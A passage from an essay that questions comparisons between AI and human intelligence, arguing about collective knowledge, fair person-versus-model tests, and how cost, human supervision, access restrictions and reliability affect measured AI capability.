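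Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that comparing AI with individuals is a mistake because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No scientist works alone, language took thousands of years of conversation to develop, and groups can do better than their most capable members. AI systems, they say, process information in isolation and do not cooperate or negotiate meaning. The systems also learn from a narrow part of human culture, since about 80% of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak.

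One reply is that AI systems also pool knowledge and divide work. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it draws on much of the same culture as a person who reads. Agents can share a job, as they did in the RLI, where one agent criticised another's drafts and the results improved. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger could answer that the knowledge still came from people, and that exchanging files is very different from belonging to a society. But people also get most of their knowledge from others, and a model that depends on human writing isn't limited to the range of any one writer. For example, the few hundred languages with a regular presence online are a small share of the world's total, but far more than any person speaks.

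The collective argument also weakens the claim that the brain is the most versatile computing system. If humanity's range comes from cooperation and culture, a single brain has only a small part of it. Comparing humanity with all AI systems is also flawed if humanity's tools count toward its range. AI systems are among those tools, so machines can never have the wider range, however capable they become.

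To test whether the brain's versatility is a limit for machines, the fairest comparison is between one person and one model, both with ordinary tools such as a computer, a search engine and somewhere to keep notes. Without tools, the comparison would be less informative, because people do most skilled work with tools and a model alone can only produce output for something else to act on. The person should not use the model, and the model should not be able to ask a person for help, or each would get credit for the other's abilities.

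This rule treats a notebook differently from a language model because of how far each can be trusted. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's thinking if it is always at hand, easy to consult and trusted without checking. Margondai and colleagues point out that a language model does not meet the last condition, because users should check its answers. Consulting one is more like asking a colleague.

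Copies of a model make it harder to say what counts as one machine. A second copy that checks the first one's work brings no new skills, much like a person rereading their own draft. Copies with different training are more like a team, so counting them as one system means comparing a single brain with a whole team.

### Cost, permission and reliability

Real work includes difficulties that test designers may not think of, such as a client who doesn't know what they want. It also shows whether anyone will accept the result. But whether people use AI for a job depends on much more than whether the AI could do it.

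People at work choose which tasks to give an AI and correct its output, which can make it look more capable than it is. OpenAI says its finance team used an AI agent to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. This result does not measure how well the agent would have done without the team.

Changes in demand are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Clients may be paying people for the parts AI can't do, or ordering bigger projects because AI has made each part cheaper. Both companies also benefit if AI appears to create work for freelancers.

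A model may be able to do a job but go unused because it costs too much. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each RLI project, and half of the projects had cost the client $200 or less, so even if it succeeded, a client with a small project might save very little. OpenAI estimated that models could do GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than professionals, but the estimate leaves out the time people spend supervising the model and fixing its mistakes.

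Restrictions on who can use AI, and for what, can also hide what it is able to do. PYMNTS reports that a model called GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers. Most people who use OpenAI's models will therefore never see one do this. Many countries also allow only licensed people to prescribe medicine, so the absence of AI prescribers is very little evidence of what the models could do.

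The need for reliability favours narrow machines over versatile ones. An employer can easily find a use for a program that does one task correctly 99.9% of the time. If a model does a thousand different tasks correctly 90% of the time, somebody has to check everything it does.
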